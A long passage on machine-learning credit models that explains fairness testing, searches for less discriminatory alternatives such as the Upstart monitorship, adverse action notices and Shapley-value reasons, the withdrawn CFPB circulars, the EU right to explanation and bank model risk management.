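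The formula leaves out the lender's profits and any gap between groups. It also counts every loan equally, so if 95% of past borrowers had long credit histories, better estimates for the other 5% have little effect on the result. FinRegLab warns that large groups can dominate a model in this way. Developers can give small groups more weight by sampling them more often, but FinRegLab considers representative data a better remedy.

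### What people decide

Developers first have to define default. The Colorado applicant once paid a card bill 40 days late. A borrower who was that late on a loan payment in the first year would count as a defaulter if "default" means being 30 days late at any time in the first 12 months, but as a good customer if it means being 90 days late within 24 months. A model trained on the 30-day definition would steer the lender away from people who pay late but do pay.

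Upstart's model predicts early repayment as well as default and combines the two into an estimate of the loan's cash flow, according to Relman Colfax's *Third Report of the Independent Monitor* (2022). Investors care about early repayment because it reduces the interest they earn.

Developers also choose the past loans the algorithm learns from. Upstart's training data contained only loans that the company had approved and applicants had accepted. If an earlier model wrongly rejected a certain kind of applicant, the next model's training data will contain few or no examples of such people repaying. Some developers use reject inference, which fills the gap with estimated outcomes for rejected applicants, but a model trained on those estimates can inherit their errors.

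Developers can then forbid certain patterns. A monotonicity constraint, for example, lets the estimated risk move in only one direction as a variable rises. If the constraint applies to missed payments, an additional missed payment can never improve an applicant's score when the rest of the file stays the same. The invented data below show why a lender might want this constraint.

| Late payments in the past year | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate | Estimate with constraint |
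|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 480 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 165 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 400 | 68 | 17% | 16.6% |
| 3 or more | 100 | 15 | 15% | 16.6% |

Without the constraint, an applicant with two late payments could lower their estimated risk by paying late a third time. The constraint prevents any split that gives a lower risk to people with more late payments, so the algorithm keeps the last two rows together and estimates their risk at 16.6% (83 defaults among 500 borrowers). The model fits the old loans slightly less well but will probably do better on new ones, since the dip to 15% comes from only 15 defaults.

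The constraint can also introduce errors. Suppose people who use a moderate share of their available credit are the safest borrowers. A model required never to lower its risk estimate as use rises would have to rate people who hardly use their cards as at least as safe as those moderate users. FinRegLab says some lenders constrain most variables but allow exceptions for patterns that are especially strong and intuitive, so someone has to judge which patterns qualify.

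Finally, developers decide when to stop adding trees. They hold back some loans from training and check the loss on those as well. Suppose that as the model grows from 400 to 2,000 trees, the loss falls from 0.28 to 0.21 on the training loans but rises from 0.32 to 0.36 on the held-back loans. The extra trees have fitted chance patterns in the training data, so the developers should stop nearer 400.

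### The adverse impact ratio

Lenders often measure how a model affects different groups by calculating the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of a comparison group. If a model approves 60% of comparison group A and 36% of protected group B, the ratio is 36 / 60 = 0.60. An alternative model that approves 58% of group A and 45% of group B has a ratio of 45 / 58 = 0.78. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the alternative would approve 90 more people in group B and 20 fewer in group A.

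Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80, or four-fifths, is a warning sign. Both models fall below that threshold. Relman Colfax used a stricter threshold of 0.90 for Upstart. US law generally bars lenders from recording race outside mortgage lending, so they have to estimate it, usually from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates lead to errors in the ratio.

The ratio can also improve without helping anyone. If a lender cut group A's approval rate from 60% to 45% and left group B's at 36%, the ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.80. The ratio also doesn't account for risk. As Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), a low approval rate may reflect a real difference in creditworthiness.

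Relman Colfax measured the gaps at Upstart without adjusting for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory substitute. It treated a low ratio as a reason to look for such a substitute, not as proof of a violation. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, likewise says that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, and that deciding whether it is takes a judgement about norms and context.

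### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Suppose the default rate is 7% among borrowers approved by the first model and 7.6% among those approved by the alternative. If, as before, the lender earns $900 on each repaid loan and loses $6,600 on each default, the first model's 960 loans earn an average of $375 each, or $360,000 in total. The alternative's 1,030 loans earn an average of $330 each, or $339,900. Switching to the alternative costs the lender $20,100, which is about 5.6% of its profit, or $223 for each additional approval in group B.

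If the alternative's default rate were 7.3%, it would earn slightly more than the first model. Chance could easily move the default rate on 1,030 loans by 0.8 percentage points in either direction, so one batch of loans would not show whether the alternative earns less than the first model.

Under the traditional disparate-impact test, which now matters mainly in state law, a lender may have to replace a model if another would serve the same legitimate purpose with a smaller gap between groups. Courts and agencies have never agreed on how well the alternative must perform. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) read the case law as not requiring lenders to accept large costs, but also not requiring the alternative to be free of cost.

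Lenders have made their own rules for when an alternative model performs well enough. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three that recur: the alternative is within one or two percentage points of the current model's performance, it falls within the current model's margin of error, or it still outperforms an earlier version of the lender's system. Relman Colfax reports that some institutions accept a fall of up to 5% in a standard measure of accuracy because they would tolerate the same fall before rebuilding a model. This is a good test of consistency, because a lender that keeps using a model after its accuracy has dropped by 5% can hardly call a 2% drop unacceptable when the change benefits refused applicants.

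Developers can measure how much profit a bank would give up for a smaller gap, but they have no special authority to decide how much it should give up. Senior managers have that authority, but they also have an interest in giving up as little as possible. There is therefore a good case for having a regulator or legislature set the standard, and having managers turn it into a written tolerance before the search for a model starts. If managers wait for the results, they can choose a tolerance that favors the model they already prefer.

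### Ways to find an alternative

The simplest search removes different combinations of variables, retrains the model each time and compares the results. Other methods change the training itself.

Reweighing changes how much each past loan counts in the loss function. In the earlier college example, 80 of 1,000 borrowers in group A defaulted and 160 of 1,000 in group B, an overall rate of 12%. At that rate, each group would have had 120 defaults. Developers therefore count each default in group A 120 / 80 = 1.5 times and each default in group B 120 / 160 = 0.75 times. Repaid loans get weights of about 0.96 in group A and 1.05 in group B.

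In the weighted data, 12% of borrowers from type X colleges default, as do 12% of the others. The type of college no longer helps predict default, so using it would not make the algorithm more accurate. A variable that distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones within each group remains useful. But the weighted data misstate both groups' risk as 12%, when the true rates were 8% and 16%. Developers need to know or estimate each past borrower's group, but the finished model does not use a new applicant's group.

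Adversarial debiasing adds a second model, which predicts an applicant's group from the credit model's output. The algorithm trains the credit model to predict default well while making the second model fail. In a simple version, it minimises

L(default) − λ × L(group),

where L(group) is the second model's loss. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary credit model. A larger λ gives more importance to hiding the group and less to predicting default, and a person chooses its value.

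Developers can also train many models and compare them. Training usually involves chance, for example in which loans the software holds back. Repeating it can therefore produce models that are almost equally accurate but treat individuals differently. One model might estimate the Colorado applicant's risk at 14% and another at 11%, low enough for approval. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a refused applicant who could produce an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between men and women could have a claim against the lender.

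Hays and colleagues trained about four million models on public data related to lending, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Most of the reduction in the gap came early, and after about 60 models, each additional one reduced it by only hundredths of a percent on average.

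A lender can show when it is reasonable to stop searching for alternative models, which answers a common complaint that the search could go on forever. If the lender draws models at random from the same process, the 61st has only a 1 in 61 chance of beating the best of the first 60. Hays and colleagues developed a procedure that calculates an upper limit on the expected gain from one more model. The lender can stop when that limit falls below the gain that would justify the cost of training, and can show the calculation to a court.

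Hays and colleagues' training runs cost about $165 in total, but each used only 3,000 records. They expect models trained on a lender's much larger data to vary less and cost more. The model with the smallest gap in a test may have it partly by luck, so a lender should check it on fresh data.

### What the searches have found

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested several methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The study was released as a preprint in July 2026 and has since been published in a journal. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The protected group combined ethnic and economic disadvantage.

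| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

None of the basic models used sensitive characteristics, yet even logistic regression had a ratio well below 0.80. Among applicants who would repay, its approval rate for the disadvantaged group was 16.5 percentage points lower. The neural network was more accurate but had a wider gap. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 0.011.

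The model with adversarial debiasing was less accurate than the neural network but beat logistic regression on both measures. A lender replacing an old scorecard could therefore use part of the gain in accuracy to narrow the gap and still predict defaults more accurately than before. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a single lender, and the trade-off may differ with other lenders' applicants and data. The sample had a default rate of 15.2%, and since only borrowers can default, it presumably excludes people the lender had refused.

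Machine learning does not always widen gaps. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) cites a study by Bono and colleagues, which found that machine-learning models were more accurate than scorecards on a large UK credit dataset without being systematically less fair. A lender has to test its own model to find out whether it widens gaps.

### The dispute over Upstart's model

The most detailed public test of a working credit model was at Upstart. In its 2020 no-action letter, the CFPB required the company to research less discriminatory alternatives. Later that year, Relman Colfax began monitoring Upstart under an agreement between the company, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. Two firms of analysts took part in the testing.

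The approval gap for Black applicants put the adverse impact ratio below 0.90, so Relman Colfax trained many versions of the model with different variables and training settings. It ruled out any that created a significant new gap for another protected group. Most of the rest were too inaccurate or narrowed the original gap too little. The report focuses on two alternatives and compares them with Upstart's own model.

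| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Both alternatives raised the ratio for Black applicants, but only Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's own model predicts perfectly, which Relman Colfax knew to be untrue, and they leave out refused applicants who would have repaid. Under these estimates, the parties' interests differed, since Upstart would have earned more in fees from the additional loans while its partners would have borne the expected loss.

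To decide whether an alternative was accurate enough, Relman Colfax looked at how much the error of Upstart's model varied by chance. Upstart divides its past loans into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. From five such measurements, the monitor calculated that the average error was uncertain by about 10 points either way. It proposed accepting any alternative within that range, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed.

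Upstart had replaced its model before the work was complete, so Relman Colfax recommended the method for future versions. The company adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected this one. In a joint announcement, Upstart said the monitor's method would unacceptably compromise accuracy. It also argued that a platform dependent on outside investors has less room for error than a traditional bank.

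The monitor and Upstart would judge the following invented example differently. Suppose a model's errors on five sets of loans are 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220, and an alternative's errors are 5 points higher on each set. The first model's average error is 200, with an uncertainty of about 7 points. Under the monitor's method, the alternative's average of 205 is within that range. Upstart instead compares the models on each set and would conclude that the alternative is less accurate because its error is higher every time.

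Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether a difference exists. But as the monitor, Relman Colfax, pointed out, a real difference can be too small to matter. The firm tested this by training a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five groups of the later loans. The firm advised caution because it had used some later data to choose the variables.

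The monitor's standard also has a weakness, because its tolerance depends on how precisely someone measures the error. Taking 15 measurements instead of five shrinks the range from about 10 points to about 5, but an error still costs investors the same amount. A tolerance expressed in lost profit or additional defaults would be easier to defend.

The choice of target mattered too. When Relman Colfax looked only at defaults, Model 2 predicted them as well as Upstart's model did, so its higher error presumably came mostly from predicting early repayment. A lender that wants to avoid borrowers who cannot pay would lose no accuracy by using Model 2, while one that wants to forecast investors' returns would lose a little.

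Relman Colfax's *Fourth and Final Report of the Independent Monitor* (2024) warns that a lender will rarely if ever adopt an alternative model if it must be as accurate as the current one. Developers have already tuned the current model to do well on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score slightly worse. Upstart replied that its stricter approach could still narrow gaps substantially by using adversarial debiasing. The monitor did not verify this claim. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use the technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80.

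### Whether adjusting for groups is unequal treatment

Critics argue that choosing a model because it approves more people from one group is itself a form of discrimination. Applicants just above the cut-off may lose a loan they would otherwise have received, for reasons unrelated to their finances.

Coots and colleagues provide evidence for this objection. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019 without human involvement. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%.

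The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same variables. Without information on race or sex, the model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors but reduced approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average APR by 0.8 points. Using that model would also be illegal disparate treatment. On this platform, an adjustment that approved more Black applicants would have narrowed the approval gap but increased the underestimate of their risk.

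Supporters of searches for alternatives can reply that the answer depends on the method. Alcarva also tested reject-option adjustment, which typically changes decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group. This adjustment treats two applicants with the same estimate differently because of their group, whereas a model chosen from among those that don't use race applies one rule to everybody. The lender chooses that rule partly for its effect on groups, but it has to choose somehow among models that are about equally accurate, and nobody has a right to the model that training happened to produce first. This reply is strong for Model 2 and weaker for Model 4, which would have approved more people likely to default and so could have harmed some of the borrowers it was supposed to help.

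Looking at results by group can also reveal errors that hurt a group. In the study by Coots and colleagues, women paid too much for their level of risk, and more accurate estimates would have raised their approval rate by 1.5 percentage points. Upstart now tests whether its model overestimates the risk of default for any protected group.

The study is limited evidence against adjusting approvals because it covers only the pricing of loans that one platform made, infers race and sex from names, and uses a measure of profit that cannot detect wrongful refusals. It also does not establish why the model underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with similar finances may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends. Upstart has blamed approval gaps on "decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving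 AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. If that is right, an accurate model will reproduce some of the gap, and someone has to decide whether lenders should bear the cost of narrowing it.

Upstart has accepted some adjustment of this kind. After it stopped grouping colleges by admission scores, it grouped them by graduates' average income, first adjusting the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for colleges of that type, the model treats it like one of the remaining colleges whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for those colleges. The model therefore rates some students higher for attending a college that does well among similar colleges, even if its graduates earn less in dollars.

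The company also proposed a special purpose credit programme, which federal law at the time allowed lenders to design for disadvantaged groups. The programme would have offered lower rates to some applicants based on where they lived, and each lending partner could have chosen whether to join. This would have separated the estimate of risk from the decision to help a group, so partners could see what the help cost them. The monitor and the two organisations discussed the plan but declined to collaborate on or endorse it.

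## Explaining a refusal to the applicant

Applicants never see a model's weights or the tests that a lender runs on them, so the Colorado applicant has to rely on the letter. If it gives a late payment as a reason, the applicant can check the card statement and may find that the payment was on time. If it gives no reason, the applicant can't tell which entries in the credit report mattered. Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment suggested that an employee who reopens the case needs the same information. Reasons do not correct an error, but the applicant and the employee both need them to know where to look for one.

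### What the notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a section of Regulation B, sets the US rules on adverse action notices. Within 30 days of receiving a completed application, the bank must tell the applicant in writing what it decided, describe the ban on discrimination and name the federal agency that enforces it. It must also either give specific reasons or explain that the applicant has a right to them. If the bank leaves out the reasons and the applicant asks for them within 60 days of the notice, the bank must supply them within 30 days of the request. Even an applicant who asks on the day of the refusal may therefore wait up to 60 days after completing the application to learn the reasons.

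The lender must give specific reasons for the refusal, including the principal ones. Regulation B rules out two common evasions: saying that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and saying that the applicant's score was too low. For the Colorado refusal, it would be true but insufficient to say, "Your estimated risk of 14% exceeded our limit of 12%."

*Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on the section, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not omit a principal factor, even one whose connection with repayment is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. The CFPB requires no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can give "length of residence" without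 adding that the residence was too short. For the Colorado applicant, "proportion of card limits in use" would probably be enough, without the 75% figure or any indication of what figure would have been acceptable.

Human involvement changes which reasons the bank must give. If the model alone refuses an applicant, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If a fixed rule refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the bank must name the bankruptcy. If the applicant passes the model and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the model's estimate falls in a band that the bank refers to an officer, the reasons must come from both the scored factors and the officer's review. A bank that adds a reviewer therefore needs to record what that person looked at so that it can write an accurate refusal notice.

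The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a bank that relied on a credit report to disclose that it did. If the bank used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. The CFPB does not accept these factors as a substitute for the reasons ECOA requires, because they explain the score and not the decision. For example, too many recent applications might have lowered the applicant's score, while card use led the platform's model to reject the loan. The applicant is also entitled to a free copy of the report, which matters because a notice that mentions a late payment need not identify the account or the date.

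On a platform, the company that knows why an application was refused may not be the one required to tell the applicant. A bank can have another firm send the notice. The CFPB does not hold the bank liable for that firm's mistakes if the bank supplied accurate information in time and has reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes. In the Colorado arrangement, that information comes from the platform, so the bank may not have this protection if the platform gets the reasons wrong.

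### How developers extract reasons from a model

With a points scorecard, staff can find the reasons by subtraction. In one method the CFPB accepts, they compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose those averages are 28 points for late payments, 12 for card use and 17 for length of credit history. The Colorado applicant scored 15, 10 and 25, which is 13 points below average for late payments, 2 below for card use and 8 above for credit history. The CFPB also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, and any other method that gives substantially similar results to either comparison.

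Boosted trees do not give each factor a fixed number of points, so developers need another way to divide up the estimate. A common choice is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the winnings of a team among its members. In a credit model, the variables are the members, and the "winnings" are the difference between the applicant's estimated risk and a reference estimate. The software starts with a reference applicant and switches the variables one at a time to the real applicant's values, noting how much each switch changes the estimate. The change can depend on the order of the switches, so the software averages over every possible order:

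φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of variable i, n is the number of variables, and the sum covers every set S of the other variables. The estimate v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i.

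This example uses an invented model with three variables. A typical applicant to the Colorado platform has no late payments, uses 35% of their card limits and has 12 years of credit history, and the model estimates their risk at 10%. The Colorado applicant has one late payment, uses 75% and has eight years of history. The table shows the model's estimate for each combination of the two applicants' values.

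| Values taken from the Colorado applicant | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Late payment | 10.6% |
| Card use | 11.8% |
| Length of history | 10.8% |
| Late payment and card use | 13.2% |
| Late payment and length of history | 11.4% |
| Card use and length of history | 12.6% |
| All three | 14.0% |

The late payment adds 0.6 percentage points if card use is still at 35%, and 1.4 points if it has already risen to 75%. Using the weights in the formula, its contribution is:

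⅓ × 0.6 + ⅙ × 0.6 + ⅙ × 1.4 + ⅓ × 1.4 = 1.0 point.

Card use adds 1.8 points without the late payment and 2.6 with it, an average of 2.2. The shorter history adds 0.8 in every order. The three contributions add up to 4 points, the difference between 10% and 14%. A notice based on them would list card use first.

Now suppose the developers compare the applicant with people who only just passed. A typical person in that group has no late payments and 12 years of history but uses 70% of their card limits. The model treats all card use above 50% alike, so it estimates this person's risk at 11.8%, which leaves only 2.2 percentage points to explain.

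| Reason | Contribution compared with all applicants | Contribution compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Card use | 2.2 | 0 |
| Late payment | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Length of history | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Card use is the main reason for the refusal in the first calculation and not a reason in the second, although the applicant, the model and the decision are the same. Both calculations are correct. One explains why the applicant looks riskier than most people who apply, and the other why they look riskier than the weakest applicants the bank accepts.

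The choice of reference group affects how useful a notice is to someone who wants to borrow. If the applicant paid the cards down below 50%, the estimate would fall to 11.4% and the bank would approve the loan. If the late payment were a mistake, correcting it would lower the estimate only to 12.6%, still above the cut-off. A notice based on people who just passed would therefore list the late payment first and omit the card balances, so it would not tell the applicant how to get the loan. With the scorecard described earlier, clearing the late payment was enough, so no reference group gives the most useful advice for every model. A developer usually chooses the group long before anyone applies.

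In practice, the software normally averages over many reference applicants instead of using one. With 800 variables there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible sets, too many to evaluate one by one, so it exploits the structure of the trees or uses sampling. Developers then group related variables and turn them into phrases, and the grouping can change which reason comes first. If five measures of card use contribute 0.3 points each and a late payment contributes 1.0, the late payment comes first when the variables are listed separately, but card use comes first, with 1.5 points, when the five measures are grouped.

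### Whether the reasons are accurate

Shapley values can misdescribe a decision even though they always add up to the right total. To calculate them, the software runs the model on invented applicants. This does little harm when the variables are loosely related, but when they are closely related, the software may invent someone who has no credit cards but uses 75% of their card limits. The model's estimate for that person means little because no past borrower was like that.

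Developers can avoid combinations of values that no real person would have by filling in values that usually go together. But the method can then assign a contribution to a variable that the model never uses. If people with low incomes tend to use more of their card limits, a low income will seem to raise the estimated risk in a model that has no income variable. A bank that listed income as a reason on the notice would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors scored in the system.

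The ranking of reasons can also be unstable. In the comparison with all applicants, the late payment and the length of history are only 0.2 points apart, so a sampling error or a retrained model could easily reverse their order. This matters little if the notice has room for both. But in a model with hundreds of variables, the fourth and fifth reasons may be just as close, and a bank that lists only four will omit the fifth. Four accurate reasons may also explain only part of the decision. If they account for 1.2 points of a 4-point difference, the applicant learns about 30% of what raised the estimate.

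In 2022, FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University published tests of open-source explanation tools and tools from seven technology companies. In one test, they changed the variables that a tool had identified and checked whether the estimated risk moved more than when they changed variables chosen at random. Some tools reliably found variables that mattered to a refusal, even in complex models, but others did not. No tool was best for every purpose, and the results also depended on how people set up the tools and interpreted their output. The products have probably changed since then, so the rankings are of limited use, but a lender can still run the same kind of test on its own model.

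According to the law firm Hudson Cook, CFPB examiners reported in early 2025 that some car lenders had not checked whether their processes for selecting the reasons for refusing credit produced accurate results.

### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB addressed the problem in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that ECOA makes no exception for lenders whose models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and it cannot use its failure to understand its own method as a defense. The CFPB noted that tools that explain a decision after it is made only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which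 may not be possible with less interpretable models.

The agency relied on the purposes that Congress and the courts had given for the notice requirement since the 1970s. A lender that knows it must explain a refusal is less likely to discriminate, and an applicant who knows the reason can improve their finances or get a mistake corrected.

A strict requirement to explain refusals may keep an accurate but opaque model out of use, and some people whom that model would have approved will stay without credit. But a lender that does not know why its model refused someone cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake. The requirement also does less harm if developers can simplify the model without losing much accuracy.

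The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB concluded that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist when its reasons do not accurately or specifically identify the actual reasons for a refusal. For instance, if a model lowered an applicant's score because of overdrafts, the lender could not tick "income insufficient" merely because it was the closest option.

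The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. The CFPB explained that it would now issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It said its guidance had often departed from the statutes, but it did not single out these two circulars. It also described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The CFPB has since archived the text of the 2023 circular, and the web page now has only a note saying so.

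The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B. Circulars never imposed legal requirements on lenders, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The agency's summary of its April 2026 amendments, in *12 CFR Part 1002*, covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programmes, but not notices. The Federal Reserve's copy of the commentary as amended in July 2026, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, still has a section on notifications. A lender with an opaque model therefore still has to give accurate reasons, and the 2022 circular's main conclusion follows from that duty.

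The withdrawal matters more for enforcement. The CFPB said it would not prioritise action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and bank supervisors can still enforce the law within their own powers, and a refused applicant can sue under ECOA. The NCLC has advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But an applicant who receives a false reason has little way of knowing that it is false, so private lawsuits are a weak substitute for examiners who can inspect the model.

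### Whether explanations help applicants find errors

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who receives it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each five invented credit applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant and decided whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for correct answers.

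Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it relied entirely on debt collection accounts and left out the applicant's £180,000 income and low card use. In the last, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. One gave an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, with the sources and the averages for past applicants. Another listed only the variables the algorithm had used, with their importance and the direction of their effect. A combined version added sources and averages to that list, and the fullest version also stated the exact decision rule. The table gives the approximate share of participants who judged each wrongful refusal correctly, and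 the share who felt confident about challenging a decision.

| | Data overview | Variables used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False debt record | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Reliance on one variable | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Confident about challenging | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Almost everyone caught the false record, and a list of the algorithm's variables helped slightly. But the more the researchers explained about the algorithm's logic, the less often participants noticed that the logic was bad. The explanations also made participants more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra detail may hide an error, or that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether it is sensible.

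A lender could not rely on applicants' opinions to choose an explanation, since the participants who felt better informed often did worse. The experiment does not show that explanations are useless, because every participant received one. It also made the false record unusually easy to find by showing the applicant's true details next to the data the algorithm had used. A US notice includes neither set of information, so a refused applicant has to get the credit report and make the comparison alone. The researchers used their own simplified model to define which refusals were wrongful because of bad logic, so that classification was partly a matter of judgement.

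The results suggest that applicants are well placed to check facts about themselves but badly placed to judge whether a model gives those facts sensible weights. A notice should therefore direct them to the facts that affected the decision and preferably show the values the lender used. Finding errors in the weights is mainly a job for trained reviewers and the people who test the model.

### The EU's right to an explanation

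European law entitles applicants to more than a list of factors. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her credit. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result and went to court when she found the answer inadequate.

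The Court held that the company had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

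For the applicant in Munich, that could be a sentence such as "If you had used less than half of your card limits, we would have approved the loan." Under the three-variable model above, this would be true whether developers compared the applicant with everybody or with those who just passed. It would also be more useful than "proportion of card limits in use", which is all the applicant in Colorado can expect. But a lender would have to word it carefully, because the applicant might spend three months paying off the cards and reapply, only to find that the bank had lowered its cut-off or replaced the model.

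The US rules have the advantage of requiring the bank to write to every refused applicant, even if some have to ask for the reasons. The right under Article 15 helps only people who make a request. It also applies only to automated decisions covered by Article 22, which since the SCHUFA judgment can include a credit bureau's score.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose. National law may not set a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. An official can therefore examine the method even when the applicant cannot, whereas a US applicant who doubts the reasons in a notice would usually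 have to sue to have the method examined.

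## How bank supervisors hold lenders responsible for their models

A US bank examiner can inspect a credit model without waiting for an applicant to sue. The examiner would usually ask whether the bank knows how often its model is wrong, who is supposed to notice the errors, and what that person would do about them, rather than whether the bank was right to refuse the Colorado applicant. These questions concern the bank's model risk management, meaning its practices for testing, approving, documenting and monitoring its models.

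Institutional oversight can catch problems that don't show up in a single file. A loan officer who rereads 20 refusals a week can't tell that approved borrowers are defaulting 30% more often than the model estimated. But it would still miss a mistake in one applicant's record, so it doesn't replace review on request.

### One model's path through a bank

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve reference SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly on 17 April 2026, describes how a bank can manage a model from development to retirement. Suppose the Colorado applicant's partner bank, which has $2 billion in assets, is about to adopt a new version of the platform's boosted-tree model. The thresholds below are invented, because the agencies let banks set their own.

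The bank starts by entering the model in its inventory, a register of the models it uses or is developing. The entry gives the model's version, the data behind it, its known limitations and its purpose, in this case assessing unsecured personal loans. If a manager later wants to use the model for car loans, the entry will show that nobody has tested it for them. The entry also names the people responsible. The head of personal lending might own the model, while someone in the risk department answers for its validation. Naming individuals matters because each member of a committee can assume that someone else has read the monitoring report.

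Validation tests whether a model works as intended and normally comes before first use. The agencies want it to involve "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. A junior analyst who finds a flaw but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge. Validators examine the model's design and compare its estimates with what borrowers later did. Because validators cannot follow a boosted model's logic line by line, the agencies accept other evidence, such as interpretability measures or a comparison with another model. For example, validators could run 5,000 old applications through both the new model and the old scorecard and study the cases where the results differ most.

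The platform that built this model may refuse to hand over its code or training data, but the agencies still expect the bank to understand the design, development data and performance of a model it buys. Validators can learn a good deal without that access, for instance by submitting the same application twice with only the late payment changed, but they cannot find out whether the training data contained thousands of duplicate records unless the platform lets them examine it. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) notes that machine learning may require new approaches to governance and validation, and this bank's contract with the platform is one such approach. If the contract does not require the platform to announce updates, the bank may spend three months validating version 7 while applicants are already getting estimates from version 8.

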